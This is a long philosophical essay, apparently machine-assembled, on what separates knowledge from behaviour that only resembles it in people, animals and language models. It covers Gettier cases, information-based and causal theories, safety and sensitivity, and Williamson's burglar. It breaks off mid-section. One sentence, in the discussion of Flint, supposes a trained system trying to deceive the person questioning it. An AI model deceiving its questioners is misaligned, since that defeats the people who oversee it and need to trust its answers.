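# What distinguishes knowledge from behaviour that only resembles it, in people, animals and machines

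## What knowing is, and what only looks like it

To know that something is the case is to stand in a certain relation to a fact. Philosophers call this propositional knowledge and write it "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p is a sentence that states the fact, such as "the shop is shut". It differs from knowing how to ride a bicycle and from knowing a person or a city. Much of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, tries to work out what knowing that p requires. Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of* counts "know" among the ten most common verbs in English, so people credit one another with knowledge all the time in everyday life. They do so based on what others say and do, which can mislead.

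Suppose Ada reads in the local news on Monday evening that the bridge on her way to work is closed. On Tuesday morning she turns off before the river and takes another road. A second driver, who has heard nothing about the bridge, turns off at the same junction because he feels like taking the other road. In a third car, the satellite navigator, which receives a traffic feed, recalculates the route and directs its owner the same way. Meanwhile, somebody at home asks a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text) about the bridge and gets the answer "closed". All four got it right, and someone who saw only that moment would have no reason to rank one above another.

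A little more detail shows differences between the cases. Ada leaves home earlier than usual, texts a colleague who uses the same bridge, and is not surprised by the barriers. If she wanted photographs of the repair works, she would use the same information to drive towards the bridge. The chance driver has no such information. The navigator has a record that resulted from the closure, but uses it only to work out routes. It is hard to say anything about the language model yet, because it could have produced the word "closed" in more than one way.

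### Justified true belief

The best-known attempt to define what Ada has and the chance driver lacks sets three conditions for knowledge. S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. This is a strong claim, because it means that anyone who meets all three conditions knows that p and no one else does.

The truth condition exists because nobody can know what is false. If the newspaper had been wrong, Ada would have believed that the bridge was closed, and acted on that belief, without knowing it. Yet when a team comes back from a hopeless position, people may say that the spectators "knew" it was going to lose. Most epistemologists treat such remarks as exaggeration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), but the philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from them that "know" does not strictly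 require truth.

Belief here means outright belief, something close to having settled the question, rather than a fair degree of confidence. In the encyclopedia's example, Walter's actions are a better guide to his belief than his words. He comes home to find that his house has burned down and says "I don't believe it", which, taken literally, would mean that he knows something he does not believe. But he then phones his insurance company, which would be mysterious if he really did not believe it. More likely, he finds it hard to come to terms with what he sees.

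Requiring justification rules out lucky guesses. Suppose the chance driver had also believed, without evidence, that the bridge was closed. His belief would have been true but, intuitively, not knowledge. Ada's belief rests on a news report, and she need not have defended it to anyone. Most people know that five plus five make ten, though they have never tried to justify it and wouldn't know how to start. But Ada's belief must be based on good grounds, and merely having them available isn't enough. In the encyclopedia's example, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and comes to believe the same thing because a black cat crosses the street. Her belief is unjustified because she didn't base it on the evidence she had.

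Philosophers disagree about what makes grounds good. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is within the believer, such as experiences she could reflect on. Externalists also count outside factors. Reliabilists, a common kind of externalist, look at whether the process that formed the belief tends to produce true beliefs. The choice between these views affects who can know anything, since a dog has reliable eyesight but probably doesn't reflect on its evidence.

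Textbooks often give the three-part account a long history. Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a chapter for students, derives it from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates holds that a correct opinion becomes knowledge once it is "tied down" by an explanation of why it is true. Historians are sceptical. In *Where Did It Come From?*, the Oxford philosopher Williamson (2022) calls it a legend that the account was standard from Plato onwards. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s.

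### Gettier's counterexample

Gettier (1963) challenged the account in a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* He starts from two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one thing, deduces another from it, and accepts the second as a result, they are justified in believing the second too.

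Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith believes both things on strong evidence, and deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is therefore true, and he is justified in believing it, but he does not know it, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket and he based it on the coins in Jones's.

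Stories like this are much older than 1963. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, finds water there under a rock. The bridge example can be changed to work the same way. Suppose the newspaper had reprinted last year's closure notice by mistake, and that during the night a barge struck one of the piers and the city shut the bridge. Ada's belief is true and she has good reason to hold it, but the notice she read has nothing to do with the barge. She still leaves early, warns her colleague and takes the detour, just as she would have done after reading a genuine notice. Nothing she does on Tuesday morning shows that she lacks knowledge, because the difference is in how she came to believe the bridge was closed.

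Many philosophers tried to repair the account with a fourth condition. One proposal is that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, as Smith's rests on the false belief that Jones will get the job. This does not seem to rule out every belief that is true by luck. Suppose James sees a robot in a field that looks just like a dog, and a real dog is a few feet away, out of his sight. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true by luck, but he does not seem to have inferred it from anything, false or otherwise. Other proposed conditions are safety (the belief could not easily have been false) and sensitivity (the person would not have held the belief if it had been false).

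In 1994 Linda Zagzebski argued that there is a general way to construct counterexamples to any condition added to justified true belief, provided a justified belief could meet that condition and still be false. The method starts with a false belief of this kind and changes the story so that the belief turns out true by luck. The belief then meets every condition, but intuitively it is still not knowledge. A definition can avoid this problem by requiring a connection between the belief and the truth that rules out luck, but it is hard to describe that connection without using the word "knowledge".

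Philosophers have not agreed on what knowledge is. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of the profession, about 24% of the 1,025 respondents counted for this question accepted or leaned towards analysing knowledge as justified true belief, 32% towards some other analysis, and 31% towards the view that it has no analysis.

Knowledge-first epistemology, which Williamson set out in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), takes knowing as basic instead of analysing it, and uses it to explain other things. On his view, knowing is a mental state in its own right, and we understand believing by reference to it, much as we understand desiring and trying by reference to the good case of intentionally bringing something about. He accepts that knowledge may entail truth and belief, but denies that it can be assembled from them. He thinks young children and non-human animals can know things,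 and perhaps robots can too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no very straightforward argument for the view, so its support has to come from how well it explains things. Whether knowledge can be defined matters less than one might expect for telling knowers from their look-alikes. Either way, there is some difference between an Ada who read a genuine notice and an Ada who read last year's, and we can ask what it is.

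### The state and its symptoms

Ada knows that the bridge is closed even while she is asleep on Monday night, neither acting on that fact nor thinking about it. Her knowledge is a disposition, a readiness to do certain things in certain circumstances. A glass on a shelf is fragile in the same sense, because it would break if it fell. But fragility shows itself in more or less one way, while Ada's readiness can show itself in indefinitely many, depending on what else she believes and wants. She would take a detour if she wanted to get to work, but drive towards the bridge if she wanted to photograph it.

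Philosophers of mind describe such a state by its functional role: what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other states. States like Ada's are typically caused by reading a notice, hearing from a neighbour or seeing the barriers. They lead people to take detours and warn others. Combined with a belief that the repairs will take a month, they produce a belief that next week's drive will be slow too. This kind of description doesn't specify what the state is made of, so it can fit a brain and, at least in principle, a memory chip or a neural network.

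Call the inner condition in virtue of which an agent knows that p, if it does know, its *knowing state*. The "if" is there for Gettier's sake. The Ada whom last year's notice misled may be in exactly the same inner condition as the Ada who knows, so the condition cannot be the whole of the matter. (Williamson would put this differently. For him the two Adas are already in different mental states, since one of them knows and the other merely believes, even if they are alike in everything internal.)

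Turning off before the river is a symptom of knowledge, roughly as a fever is a symptom of infection. It is evidence of knowledge, but one can occur without the other.

The chance driver behaves like someone who knows, but doesn't know. Schools accept a milder version of this. The philosopher John Hawthorne points out that if someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it is often enough to count those who answer "Vienna", whatever their grounds. A right answer is stronger evidence of knowledge when someone without the knowledge would be less likely to give it. When the only options are "open" and "closed", a coin-tossing guesser is right half the time, so one right answer is only twice as likely from somebody who always knows as from the guesser. Ten right answers about ten different bridges are 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely. Ten right answers therefore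 more or less rule out luck, but the navigator could also get all ten right, and the doubt there is whether something so accurate and so narrow counts as knowing.

The opposite error is to miss real knowledge because behaviour doesn't show it. Ada may know that the bridge is closed on Tuesday but do nothing about it because she has the day off. She may be lost in thought and drive up to the barriers anyway. Or she may tell a rival that the bridge is open because she wants him to be late.

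Colin Radford described a subtler case in 1966. In a quiz on English history, Albert correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he thinks he is guessing. He gets many other questions right in the same way. Radford concluded that Albert had learned these facts and never forgotten them, so he knows the date without believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both claims are controversial. Some hold that Albert does believe the date but doesn't regard the belief as knowledge, and others that an answer given with so little confidence does not express knowledge. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel found evidence that many ordinary speakers react as Radford did. On any of these readings, Albert's opinion of his own answers is a poor guide to what he has retained. A single right answer would also have been a poor guide, and it took many of them to suggest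 that he had retained anything.

### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable settings, many billions of them in the bigger models. It takes in text and produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. In training, a program feeds it text from websites, books and other sources, compares its probabilities with the piece that actually followed, and adjusts the settings slightly to make that piece more probable. The program repeats this for trillions of pieces. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results a program can check, so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text. To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next piece, software picks one of the likely pieces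 and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. Many current systems first generate some written reasoning in the same way, or run a web search and add the results to the text.

So a model can give the same answer, "closed", for quite different reasons. It may be drawing on a notice about this bridge that was in its training text or that a search added to the prompt. Or "closed" may be the likely answer to such a question about any bridge, perhaps because people mostly ask about bridges that are closed. A model that answers for this second reason is right in much the way the chance driver was. If it relies on the notice instead, it has at least some of what the navigator has, and possibly much of it.

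The difference between Ada and the others involves two connections. The first links her state to the closure itself, and it is missing when she reads last year's notice. What does this connection consist in? The second links her state to her other beliefs, her wishes and her plans. The navigator seems to have little of this second connection, and it is unclear whether knowing requires it, or how much. Since a single turn at a junction reveals neither connection, how could anyone test for them in a person, an animal or a machine?

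## The link between the fact and the state that records it

The simplest way for a state to be linked to a fact is for the two to vary together. A sensor on the bridge has this kind of link if it usually reads "closed" when the bridge is closed and "open" when it is open. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives a way to measure such links.

Suppose that on any given morning the bridge is as likely to be closed as open, and that the sensor is right 90% of the time in either case. Someone who has not looked at the sensor has one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Looking at the sensor reduces this to 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bit. The reduction, about 0.53 bit, is the *mutual information* between the bridge and the sensor. In general, the mutual information between two things is how much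 seeing one reduces our uncertainty about the other, on average. If the sensor were right only half the time, the mutual information would be zero.

A sensor that is always wrong carries a full bit, as much as a perfect one, because anyone who knows about the fault can reverse its readings. Mutual information therefore measures what somebody could work out from a state if they knew how to interpret it, whether or not anybody does. It is also an average, whereas whether Ada knows that the bridge is closed concerns one fact on one Tuesday. The 90% sensor's figure of 0.53 bit covers both the mornings when it is right, and raises the probability of the truth from 0.5 to 0.9, and the mornings when it is wrong, and lowers that probability to 0.1.

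### Ruling out every alternative

Engineers who build distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines coordinate by exchanging messages, often need a guarantee rather than an average. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses developed a definition of knowledge for this purpose in the 1980s. Each running program, or process, has a local state, which is everything in its own memory at that moment, including the messages it has received. The process knows that p if p is true in every situation the system could reach in which the process has that same local state. Suppose process A sends process B a message over a line that sometimes loses messages. A does not yet know that B has received it, because A's memory would be the same if the line had lost it. A knows once B's acknowledgement arrives, because B sends one only after receiving the message. B still does not know that the acknowledgement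 reached A.

A's program need not mention knowledge. The engineer describes A as knowing things to work out what A can safely do next. On this definition, the 90% sensor never knows whether the bridge is closed, since either reading can occur in either case, while the sensor that is always wrong knows it every morning. This suits the engineer's purpose, though it sounds absurd, because she can correct the always-wrong sensor by swapping its labels, but no relabelling will guarantee that the 90% sensor is right. The definition also implies that a process knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which makes it a poor description of people.

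Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) bases a theory of human and animal knowledge on a similarly strict idea. A signal carries the information that p when the probability of p is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. (Both probabilities are conditional on what the receiver already knows about the possibilities.) A person knows that p when this information causes or sustains their belief that p. In one of Dretske's examples, a spy is waiting for a courier who will announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The pattern of the knocks has to cause the spy's belief. A spy who would have drawn the same conclusion from any noise at the door doesn't know that the courier has come. Dretske's account also gives a sensible result for the always-wrong sensor. Its reading of "open" carries the information that the bridge is closed, but a driver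 who trusts the reading believes the bridge is open, so the driver's belief isn't knowledge.

One reason to require a probability of 1 is that people pass messages on. If a reporter is right about the bridge 90% of the time, and a neighbour repeats the report correctly 90% of the time, the neighbour is right only 82% of the time. After a few more links, the figure falls close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. If 90% were enough for carrying information, each person in the chain could learn from the one before, and the last would count as knowing something on hardly any evidence.

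Ada's newspaper sometimes makes mistakes. If we count every possible misprint, the probability of a closure given a notice is perhaps 0.999, so she doesn't know that the bridge is closed even when the notice is genuine. Dretske answered by counting only relevant possibilities and treating the rest as fixed background, but it is hard to say in advance which are relevant. This problem is worse for the local-state definition. A network designer can stipulate which failures may occur, but nobody has done that for newspaper readers. Ada may also be in exactly the same local state whether she read a genuine notice or last year's, and the definition must then give the same verdict in both cases.

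Williamson uses similar models, in which a person knows that p when p is true in every world that, for all they know, is the actual one. Which worlds those are depends on more than the person's inner state. Someone in ordinary circumstances knows that they are not the victim of a wholesale deception, even though a victim can't tell that their own circumstances are not ordinary. Similarly, the Ada with the genuine notice might be able to rule out a misprint, although the misled Ada can't rule out that her notice is genuine. The model classifies both Adas correctly, but it uses what a person knows to determine which worlds remain open. It is therefore useful for tracing how claims about knowledge relate to one another, but it gives an outsider no independent way to find out who has knowledge.

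Causal theories face two other standard objections, one from fake barns and one from mathematics. Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, regards at least the early theories as obsolete because of them. In the barn case, a man drives through a district where the locals have put up dozens of painted barn fronts, and happens to look at the only real barn. The barn causes his belief that it is a barn, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it. Dretske can reply that in that district, looking like a barn does not make it certain that something is a barn. Mathematics is harder for him, because the number 341 is not prime in any situation, so no signal can raise the probability that it is not prime. An account based on information seems to cover only facts that could have been otherwise.

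### Looking for knowledge in a physical system

Dretske began with a believer and asked what information had to do with the belief. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, the first post in the series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) tries to explain knowledge without assuming a believer. He imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside, and someone who claims that knowledge is accumulating in one corner. He asks what would make this claim true in terms of physics alone.

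His reason for asking is practical. Machine learning produces systems whose inner workings nobody designed, and he would like to find out whether, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner has come to understand the psychology of the people whose home it cleans. Questioning such a system is no use if it might be trying to deceive the person asking, so he wants a definition that applies directly to its internals. He tries four definitions and rejects all of them.

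On the *resemblance* view, a region accumulates knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings, the way a chart comes to look like the coast that a ship's crew is mapping. But a computer can store the same chart as a string of ones and zeros, which looks nothing like a coast.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the code, but it is present nearly everywhere. Light reflected off the Earth strikes a rock in orbit and leaves traces in its subatomic structure, so the rock steadily gains mutual information with human affairs. Flint thinks the rock is obviously not gaining knowledge.

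He next restricts the measure to what he calls a *digital abstraction layer*. Many arrangements of electrons in a memory cell count as a 1, and someone can predict what the computer will do next from the ones and zeros alone, without knowing where the electrons are. Counting information only at a level like this rules out the traces in the rock. It does not rule out a video camera that records everything in front of it, which would accumulate more knowledge than a person who forgets most of what she sees but can understand it and act on it. Any measure of mutual information would have this difficulty. The data processing inequality, a theorem, implies that processing stored data can never increase its mutual information with the outside world. By this measure, someone who turned a month of video into a usable account of when the neighbours come home would have gained no knowledge and probably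 lost a good deal.

The fourth definition therefore looks at action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) describes a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. As observations come in, the computer settles on an estimate of the satellite's position, and the more firmly it settles, the worse it would do if the satellite were somewhere else. Flint suggests that knowledge might consist in this kind of commitment, and proposes a test for it. Suppose a go-kart's computer uses a camera to plan each bend, and a right-hand bend is swapped for a left-hand one just as the kart enters it. The kart will do worse than if the bend had been left-handed all along, because it has already begun to act on what it had found out. A simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself will do equally well in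 both cases. Adding a video recorder to the simpler kart doesn't change this, so the test correctly does not count recording alone as knowledge.

In his counterexample, a ship's crew draw an accurate chart of a coast, but the ship sinks with them and the chart before anyone has used it. It still seems wrong to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board.

In the comments, a reader writing as Pattern saw no great problem, since the ship acquired information that was then lost. Flint replied that he wants to be able to say this, but that under the action definition the ship never had any knowledge to lose. He added that a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology would worry him even if it never acted on that model. Charlie Steiner suggested that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect somebody to be able to read its charts. If so, studying a chart's atoms is not enough,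 and we also need to know who might read it.

Another reader, duck_master, defended mutual information and accepted that the rock has knowledge of human affairs. When a third reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, duck_master answered that knowledge of a particular fact can be, and suggested that knowledge is fit for action when its representation is simple enough. Flint objected that notches in a piece of wood recording the moon's path over many nights would be a very simple representation, but much less useful than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics, even one in a complicated file format.

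I think the ship is a weaker counterexample than Flint takes it to be.

The definition fails because it counts only what people actually did. If knowledge is a disposition, as Ada's was while she slept, what matters is that the crew would have used the chart if they had wanted to land. Flint comes close to this when he tells duck_master that he is after "action-readiness". But readiness has to be somebody's readiness to pursue some aim, and he had hoped to define knowledge without assuming any agents.

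A more serious problem with the go-kart test is that a system can be committed to something false. A tracker locked on to the wrong patch of sky would also do worse if someone moved the satellite further from it. Flint relies on the tracking mechanism being good enough that what it settles on matches the facts. Even a match may not be enough. The bridge really is closed, and the Ada who read last year's notice is as committed to its being closed as the Ada who read a genuine one, so the test does not distinguish them.

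One of the commenters, Chloe Thompson, proposed measuring the knowledge in a map by how much it shortens the shortest possible description of the territory. (She later withdrew the proposal because a short description can still take a very long time to unpack.) By this measure, a map with a randomly placed dot contains knowledge of an object's position if the dot happens to match it. She counted this as an advantage, since it would let us judge an inscribed rock from space without knowing who or what inscribed it. That may be reasonable for a map, but for a person it would mean counting a lucky guess as knowledge.

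### Luck

Sensitivity and safety, two of the repairs that philosophers proposed after Gettier, are conditionals about what would have happened if things had been different. Robert Nozick proposed *sensitivity* in 1981: if p had been false, S would not have believed that p. Ernest Sosa proposed *safety* in 1999: if S were to believe that p, p would be true. Each is the contrapositive of the other, but conditionals of this kind are not equivalent to their contrapositives. To assess sensitivity, we consider the situations most like the actual one in which p is false, however different those are, whereas for safety we consider only situations that could easily have come about.

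Ada's belief passes both tests if she read a genuine notice. If the city had kept the bridge open, it would not have announced a closure, the newspaper would not have printed a notice, and she would not have believed that the bridge was closed. She also could not easily have been wrong, provided the newspaper is careful. If she read last year's notice, her belief fails both tests. She would have believed the bridge was closed even if the barge had missed it and it had stayed open. The barge could easily have missed, so she could easily have been wrong.

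Nozick added that someone who knows a fact would not believe it if it were false and they used the same method to find out. Suppose a grandmother sees her grandson and can tell that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. She still knows that he is well, because she found out by looking at him, and if he were ill and she looked at him, she would notice. Nozick also required that the person would still believe the fact if it were still true in slightly different circumstances.

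Sosa's standard counterexample to sensitivity is a bag of rubbish. Someone on a high floor drops it down the chute and walks away, believing that it will soon be in the basement. They would still believe this if the bag had snagged on the way down, so the belief is insensitive. Yet it seems to be knowledge, and it is safe as long as bags hardly ever snag. Sensitivity also has an odd consequence for Ada. On Nozick's view, she can know that the bridge is closed without knowing something this implies, that the bridge is not open with a misprinted notice in the paper. If the bridge had been open and the notice a misprint, she would not have realised. Nozick accepted such results, but many others have taken them as a reason to prefer safety.

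But a safe belief may not be knowledge either. Duncan Pritchard describes a man who reads the temperature of a room from a thermometer that, unknown to him, is broken and fluctuates at random. Somebody hidden in the room watches the thermometer and adjusts the heating so that the temperature always matches the reading. The man's beliefs could hardly be false, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because the thermometer isn't responding to it.

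Someone can also seem to know something when their belief is not safe. In a case from Juan Comesaña, Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests to a Halloween party down the left-hand road. The host wants to avoid a man called Michael, so if Michael turns up, Judy is to give him the same directions and then telephone so that the party can move to another house. A guest who very nearly came disguised as Michael asks Judy the way, and she tells him. He seems to know where the party is, though he could easily have believed something false, because the party would have moved if he had worn the disguise.

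*accomplishing accomplishment* treats knowledge as a causal relation and acknowledges that it is hard to specify which accidents disqualify a true belief. The thermometer example suggests part of an answer, which is that the belief has to depend on the fact. Williamson makes a similar point when he distinguishes a belief that merely happens to match the world from one that matches it because everything that led to it went well. Neither remark is a definition. Sensitivity and safety are still useful tests, because we can vary the fact itself to test for sensitivity and the circumstances in which the agent formed the belief to test for safety.

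### What the absence of luck adds to action

If the misled Ada takes the same detour as the Ada who knows, why does it matter which of them she is? Plato raised this question in the *Meno*. Socrates says that a man who knows the road to Larissa will guide others there well, and so will a man who has never been there but has a correct opinion about the way. Meno wonders why people then value knowledge so much more than correct opinion. Socrates answers by comparing correct opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were said to be so lifelike that they ran away unless someone tied them down. He says that correct opinions are as good as knowledge while they stay, but that they don't stay long unless they are tied down.

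On this view, knowledge is better than a correct guess because it lasts. Suppose the road to Larissa bends sharply east for a mile. A traveller who knows the road expects the bend, but one who has only guessed correctly may conclude that he has gone wrong and turn back.

Williamson gives a modern version in *Knowledge and its Limits*, in a passage that Logins quotes. A burglar spends the whole night ransacking a house, at great risk of discovery. A reasonable explanation is that he knew when he went in that there was a diamond in the house. True belief would explain the search less well. He might have believed there was a diamond in the house only because someone had told him there was one under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would then probably have looked under the bed, found nothing and gone home. A burglar who knows has not based his belief essentially on a falsehood,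 so he is less likely to discover something that undermines it. Williamson concludes that, given suitable background conditions, an all-night search is more likely if the burglar entered knowing about the diamond than if he entered with a true belief that wasn't knowledge.

The useful comparison is between knowledge and *true* belief, because belief alone can be false and so would be too easy to distinguish from knowledge. According to Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, believing truly that it is raining is a mental state combined with a fact about the weather, rather than a mental state in itself. Believing that it is raining while Rome burns similarly combines a belief with a fact about Rome. If knowing, by contrast, is a mental state in its own right, one would expect it to help explain what people do.

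### Whether stable belief would do as well

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, argue that knowledge explains no behaviour that belief can't explain. They discuss another of Williamson's examples, in which a man is about to knock on your door and you are tempted not to answer. If he knows that you are in, he will probably take offence. If he has only a true belief that you are in, he is more likely to give it up when nobody comes. They agree that this is possible, but argue that the whole difference arises between the knock and the moment he takes offence. If two visitors still believe that you are in after thinking it over, they will be equally cross, even if only one of them knows. Magnus and Cohen conclude that knowledge should be compared with true belief *that will survive scrutiny*, which predicts offence just as well.

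Invented numbers make the reply clearer. Suppose 90% of the burglars who know about the diamond search until dawn. Of those who have a true belief without knowledge, half were told the diamond is under the bed, and leave when they don't find it there. The other half behave like the knowers. The chance of an all-night search is then 90% given knowledge and 45% given mere true belief, as Williamson would expect. But if we consider only the burglars who would keep their true belief after looking under the bed, the chance is again 90%, although none of them knows about the diamond.

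Good evidence at the outset would not have had this effect. A burglar who heard about the bed from the owner's trusted butler has a well-supported belief, but he will still give up when he finds nothing there. To keep him searching, his evidence would have to hold up against what he finds.

Logins answers with a dilemma. If "belief that will survive scrutiny" means stubborn belief, it is the wrong explanation, because plenty of people who know things are not stubborn about them. If it means belief that is secure whatever future inquiry finds, it looks like another description of knowledge. But a belief can, it seems, survive scrutiny without fitting either description. The Ada who read last year's notice may never look at the date, and her belief will then last all of Tuesday, though it is neither stubborn nor knowledge. It would not survive every inquiry, but it only has to last the morning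 to explain the detour she makes then.

Magnus and Cohen also point out that knowledge can be lost. The visitor may know that you are in and then forget, or wrongly talk himself out of it. They anticipate the objection that describing a belief by what will happen to it later is cheating. They reply that whatever will make the belief last is already present when he knocks, and that a theory of how beliefs persist should explain what it is.

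Logins reports a related objection from Jens Kipper. The burglar's search correlates more closely with his believing throughout the night that there is a diamond than with his having known it when he entered, or even with his knowing it throughout, since knowledge is easier to lose than belief. Logins replies that correlation is not causation, just as his digestion accompanies his afternoon walk around the office without causing it. The comparison seems unfair, because what the burglar believes at two o'clock surely does help to explain why he is still opening drawers at three. The two explanations answer different questions, since Kipper's concerns what keeps the search going at each moment and Williamson's concerns what we could have cited when the burglar entered to explain the search that followed.

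Other critics compare someone who knows something with a duplicate who does not. Bernard Molyneux imagines that somebody removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows that it is there, but he still searches all night. The blog post *reply to holmen on williamson* (2009) describes a double with the same conviction and behaviour, whose belief is false because of a wildly improbable quantum event. Williamson gives a similar case to make a different point. A well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that Lincoln has just been assassinated no longer knows that Lincoln is President, though nothing in the citizen has changed.

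Magnus and Cohen give the general argument behind these examples. Whatever makes a person's hand move must be in the person, and whether p is true generally isn't. Williamson replies that the same reasoning would count against belief. People who had never had contact with tigers, only with another species that looked exactly like them, would not have beliefs about tigers, even if they were just like us inside. His critics answer that a belief at least has an inner part, a mental representation, that can cause the action. They seem to be right about what moves the burglar's hand, but this does not refute Williamson's claim about probabilities. Logins makes a similar point in reply to Molyneux, arguing that knowledge can explain some searches without explaining every similar one.

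Da Silva (2018) discusses a further objection from critics who hold that knowledge can justify the burglar's staying only if he also knows that he knows. This would be awkward for Williamson, who argues that people often know something without being in a position to know that they know it, because our powers of discrimination are limited and knowledge needs a margin for error. The objection matters less for explaining the search, because a belief that doesn't rest on the story about the bed will survive a look under the bed, whether or not the burglar has ever considered how he came by it.

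Knowledge therefore seems unnecessary for explaining any single action, because some sufficiently durable belief will always explain it equally well. Williamson concedes that he can't prove otherwise, since he would have to rule out infinitely many substitutes for knowledge. But to choose the right substitute, we need to know what the agent will encounter, such as an empty space under a bed or the date on a newspaper. When we don't know this, "he knows" is a better basis for prediction than "he believes, and it's true". The difference will seldom show in one turn at a junction, and is more likely to show when something happens that ought to shake a badly founded belief.

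### Systems trained on text

None of these accounts was written for language models, and Flint, who does have trained systems in mind, offers no verdict on them. The accounts still bear on whether a language model could have the right sort of link to the bridge. The model has had no direct contact with the bridge, but neither had Ada when she read the newspaper. The closure led the city to issue a notice, the notice led people to write about it, and some of what they wrote may have reached the model. Dretske's account allows information to pass along such a chain as long as no step loses it. So the lack of direct contact does not by itself make a right answer accidental.

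The link between a fact and a language model's answer can fail because training on prediction makes a statement more probable when people write it often, whether or not it is true. If people write that a bridge is closed because it is closed, the model's answer depends on the fact through their honest reports. But the model learns a mistake just as effectively when thousands of people repeat it. Later training can strengthen or weaken the link, since training on ratings favours answers that raters find convincing, while training on checkable tasks favours correct ones.

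The link therefore has to be judged fact by fact. A model whose training ended before Monday, and which has no access to later text, has no link to this closure, even if it answers "closed". A model that gives the same answer about every bridge fails the sensitivity test, because it would have given that answer even if the bridge had been open. A model that takes its answer from a genuine notice in its input can pass if a different notice would have led it to a different answer. On this first connection, it would then be about as well placed as Ada, and better placed than Ada in the case where she read last year's news.

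## Whether a knowing state must connect with other beliefs, desires and intentions

A satellite navigator with a live traffic feed is at least as well linked to the bridge as Ada is. So if the navigator still doesn't know that the bridge is closed, the reason must be how it uses its record. Ada can use what she read for almost anything she wants to do, whereas the navigator can use its record only to work out routes. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must be able to use information this widely to know something, or whether this ability only makes the knowledge more valuable.

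### The rat and the poison

The best-known argument that wider use is necessary comes from Evans (1981). In *Reply*, he considers a rat that fell ill after eating a certain food and now won't touch it. Evans thought that people who say the rat believes the food is poisonous shouldn't mean it seriously.

Wright (1986) retells the argument in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* and lists what a person who believed the food was poisonous might do. They might avoid it, as the rat does, keep it from their family, or make sure that their family ate it. They might take a little more each day to build up resistance, a large amount to kill themselves, or a smaller amount to make themselves too ill to meet an obligation. What they do depends on what else they believe and want, so the one belief can serve indefinitely many projects, while the rat's state serves only one.

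This flexibility matters because a belief produces behaviour only in combination with a desire. Believing that a food is poisonous leads someone who wants to stay well to refuse it, and someone with a grudge to slip it into another person's tea. If the behaviour changes to suit the desire, we have reason to think that there are two states and that one of them records a fact. The only desire involved in the rat's case is to avoid distress, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous predicts nothing beyond what we already expect of an animal that was ill after eating the food and now avoids it. Wright says we might begin to take talk of the rat's beliefs seriously if it moved some of the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from the food and dropped a little into the experimenter's tea.

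Ada passes this test easily, since she would drive towards the bridge if she wanted to photograph it and might lie to a rival about the closure. The navigator does less well, though better than the rat. It combines its record of the closure with the destination its owner enters, and perhaps with a setting to avoid tolls, but it uses that record only to choose routes.

John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also seems to have few uses. Wright replies that people act differently on even this knowledge depending on their aims, because someone who knows the plot can tell it, lie about it or keep quiet. What matters is therefore whether a person's behaviour would change appropriately if they wanted something else, not how many things they have actually done with the knowledge.

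Wright points out that a person can show an intention to avoid a food by trying and failing to avoid it, as well as by succeeding. Someone who means to avoid peanuts may eat them after misreading a label, and if labels prove unreliable, will start asking the cook. Misguided attempts and changes of method like these are signs of an intention, and a fixed habit of turning away from a smell involves neither.

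Evans's argument is about belief, so it applies to knowledge only if knowing something requires believing it. On most accounts of knowledge, it does. But Radford thought Albert, the quiz contestant, knew the date of Queen Elizabeth's death without believing it. Someone who agreed with Radford could accept all of Evans's claims about the rat's beliefs and still hold that the rat knows the food is poisonous.

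### States below the level of belief

Stephen Stich made a similar distinction within the human mind in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). Subdoxastic ("below belief") states carry information and help to produce our beliefs. Examples include the states the brain uses to judge distance or to work out the structure of a sentence. Stich gave two features that distinguish beliefs from these states.

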